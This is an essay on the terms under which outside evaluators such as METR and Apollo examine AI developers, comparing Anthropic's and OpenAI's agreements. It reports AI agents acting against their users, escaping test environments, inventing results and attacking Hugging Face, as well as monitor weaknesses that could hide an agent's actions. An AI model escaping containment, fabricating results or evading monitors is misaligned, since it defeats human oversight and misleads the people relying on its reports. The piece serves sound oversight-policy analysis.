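Anthropic's practices cover cyber tests on models with reduced safeguards and exempt customers who use safeguarded models such as Fable 5. They would therefore not apply to a nonprofit whose agent trains small models.

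It should adopt some of them anyway. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR published a report in May on AI agents inside four large developers, documenting 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from their test environments and some invented results. Those developers had security departments, but a three-person group may not have anyone who would notice such incidents.

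Suppose such a group leaves an agent running for 48 hours on an experiment, with permission to search the web. Blocking all internet access would stop the agent from reading papers, so the group could allow only a short list of sites. It could also keep its access keys where the agent can't read them, write the limits into the prompt, and run a monitor that halts the experiment if the agent tries to reach any other site. If the monitor halts the run on a Saturday night, somebody has to be reachable to respond to the alert, or the group must accept that the run will stay stopped until Monday.

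Building all this could take weeks of an engineer's time, which is a lot for a group of three. The developer could instead supply a ready-made environment along with the agent. Any fault in it would then affect every group, just as Irregular's affected four developers. Even so, one environment that specialists attack and repair is likely to be safer than 400 home-made ones, provided someone other than its builder also tests it.

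### Inviting the outsiders in

A developer can bring outside assessors into its own environment instead of relying on theirs. This doesn't guarantee containment, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's environment. But it lets the developer control the devices and the network, and it lets assessors see material that is unavailable from outside, such as training records and internal monitoring.

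The terms of such work have varied widely. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. In summer 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI on site for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

METR and Redwood Research also each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two worked under escort, on OpenAI's computers, between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has fixed the flaws that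 affected its production safeguards, though the researchers have not verified this. The public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose anything it redacted.

Two escorted visitors using borrowed laptops found faults that the company needed to know about. The public terms were much worse than the access they were given.

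### Anthropic's terms for METR

The six METR employees who received near-employee access to Anthropic in October have much better terms. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff must withhold only customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

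METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may comment publicly on the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development caused concern in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

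METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without permission. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable to the company, which, unlike a bank, can choose its examiners and dismiss them.

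Anthropic has also chosen one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. METR's access is impressive, but Anthropic's other evaluators may not be as independent.

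### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how models behave and how well developers test them, and Goodfire makes tools for interpreting a model's internals.

In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. A dash marks a term that press accounts of the agreements do not specify.

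| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour |
| Length | – | Four months | Six weeks, with perhaps eight more in early 2027 | – |
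| What it may see | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring systems | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Whom it may speak to | – | Authorised employees | Researchers who can provide context | – |
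| Who approves those contacts | – | OpenAI, though Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI | – |
| What OpenAI may withhold | Material outside the agreed access | Anything it can't technically supply, or that would endanger security or intellectual property | Anything it hasn't approved in advance | – |
| What the assessor may publish | – | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Lessons and findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

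In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, Mother Jones reports.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. OpenAI has agreed not to hide information merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo can explain how the redaction weakens Apollo's conclusions.

Apollo has a harder time publishing what employees tell it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rule that Apollo can use such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can search the logs for the gap, provided its agreed access includes them. If it doesn't, and OpenAI won't confirm the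 engineer's statement, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, and readers will have to guess how serious it was.

This is still much more than the summer's investigators had. Three of them were on site for six days, which is at most 18 working days in total. Apollo's six researchers will have about 500 working days over four months, or 28 times as many.

In October, METR proposed that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. The access OpenAI agreed to give METR falls short of that. METR also envisaged a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed work is narrower. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The run is OpenAI's largest, which makes it a sensible place to look for problems,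 and choosing it doesn't look like an attempt to hide them.

Anthropic's terms for METR are better than OpenAI's on nearly every point that outsiders can compare. Anthropic lists what its employees must not say, while OpenAI lists the employees who may speak. METR can also examine Anthropic's practices in general. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

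### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. She also objected that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff message one another. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

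Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among the sharpest critics of the new structure, which they argue makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. According to thezvi, all three had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, and the ostensible reason for their dismissal was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled hearing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's promise. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

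The terms support much of the dismissed employees' complaint, though people who have just lost their jobs may not be neutral about their former employer, and outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The dismissals may make other employees cautious about speaking to assessors, even if the written rules allow it.

Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, took a milder view. He found METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step towards better ones.

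OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they have a way to get company statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord on independent assessments.

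The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot but a poor one for falling short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI already knows what access its employees have.

### Security or protection from scrutiny

OpenAI has secrets to protect. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so one of its employees could accidentally reveal one company's training method to the other. The Straits Times notes that AI companies fear such leaks. METR could use a separate team for each company and bar the teams from discussing their work with each other, as law firms do when they represent competitors.

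The number of assessors is small, however. The formula from the comparison with laboratory staff gives a sense of the risk. Suppose that six assessors join 3,000 employees, that each assessor is ten times as likely as an employee to be compromised, and that each could do as much harm. They would add

(6 / 3,000) × 10 × 1 = 2%

to the existing risk. If only 200 employees had the same level of access, the figure would be 30%. (All these inputs are invented.) Security is therefore a weak reason to keep six people out of systems that thousands of employees use, but a much better reason to keep them away from something that the company restricts even internally.

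Company laptops and escorts easily pass this test. They make it harder to copy files, and their main drawback for assessors is inconvenience, although an escort shouldn't sit in on interviews. Withholding architectural details is also reasonable, since a rival would want them and assessors can study most misbehaviour without them.

Whether to share training code with assessors is harder to decide. The code may show why a model learned to cheat, but it also contains methods that a competitor would pay for. Letting assessors read and run it on site would largely meet their need for evidence and the developer's need for secrecy.

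OpenAI's embedded assessors are also barred from Slack. A company's messages contain product plans, personal matters and probably some passwords, so the principle of least privilege counts against opening all of them. But the ban also covers the channels where staff discuss safety incidents and monitoring, and OpenAI could give assessors access to those.

The list of approved employees has little to do with security, because employees outside it already know secrets and have a duty to keep them. Anthropic instead relies on a few forbidden subjects. The requirement to involve OpenAI when an unlisted employee contacts an assessor is worse, because it exposes the person most likely to bring bad news. OpenAI could instead let employees approach assessors in confidence and forbid both sides from discussing architecture or customer data.

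(OpenAI may also have a legal motive. California sued it in the same week, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company facing such a case has good reason to worry about what employees tell outsiders, but that is a reason to protect the company, not the model.)

A developer should screen any of the assessors' staff who will work near unreleased models. But if it can reject a person without giving a reason, it can reject the critic who knows best where to look for problems. An independent body could do the screening against published criteria and tell the developer only whether each person passed. The FBI already checks laboratory workers in a similar way under the Select Agent Program.

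The agreement for the summer review stopped METR and Redwood from independently disclosing what OpenAI had redacted. This added little security, because readers can't learn a method from a redacted paragraph. Apollo's new terms are a clear improvement, and METR's terms at Anthropic are better still because the categories of redaction are fixed beforehand.

The rules on scope are the hardest to judge. Under least privilege, assessors can see only what their task requires, so a company that helps define the task for its own assessment knows in advance what they won't examine. A developer could keep most of the security benefit by letting assessors choose a few extra records each month without notice. They would still see only a small part of the company's secrets, but the company couldn't know in advance which part.

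### Assessors still lack agents for their own research

All these programmes give outside groups access to models so they can study them. OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power for independent testing, but nothing in the published terms lets them use its models for their own research.

Assessors do need good agents for the assessment itself. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, complained that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. An assessor with a weak agent might miss what a stronger agent would find in the same logs. Developers should include their best research agents among the tools they provide, and let assessors check the results with another company's model in case the agent overlooks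 its own failures.

An embedded assessor could in principle also use the company's agent for outside projects. This would be convenient for her, but it would give her organisation a reason to be lenient. If METR's whole research programme ran on agents that Anthropic could withdraw, METR might lose far more than its six desks after a harsh report.
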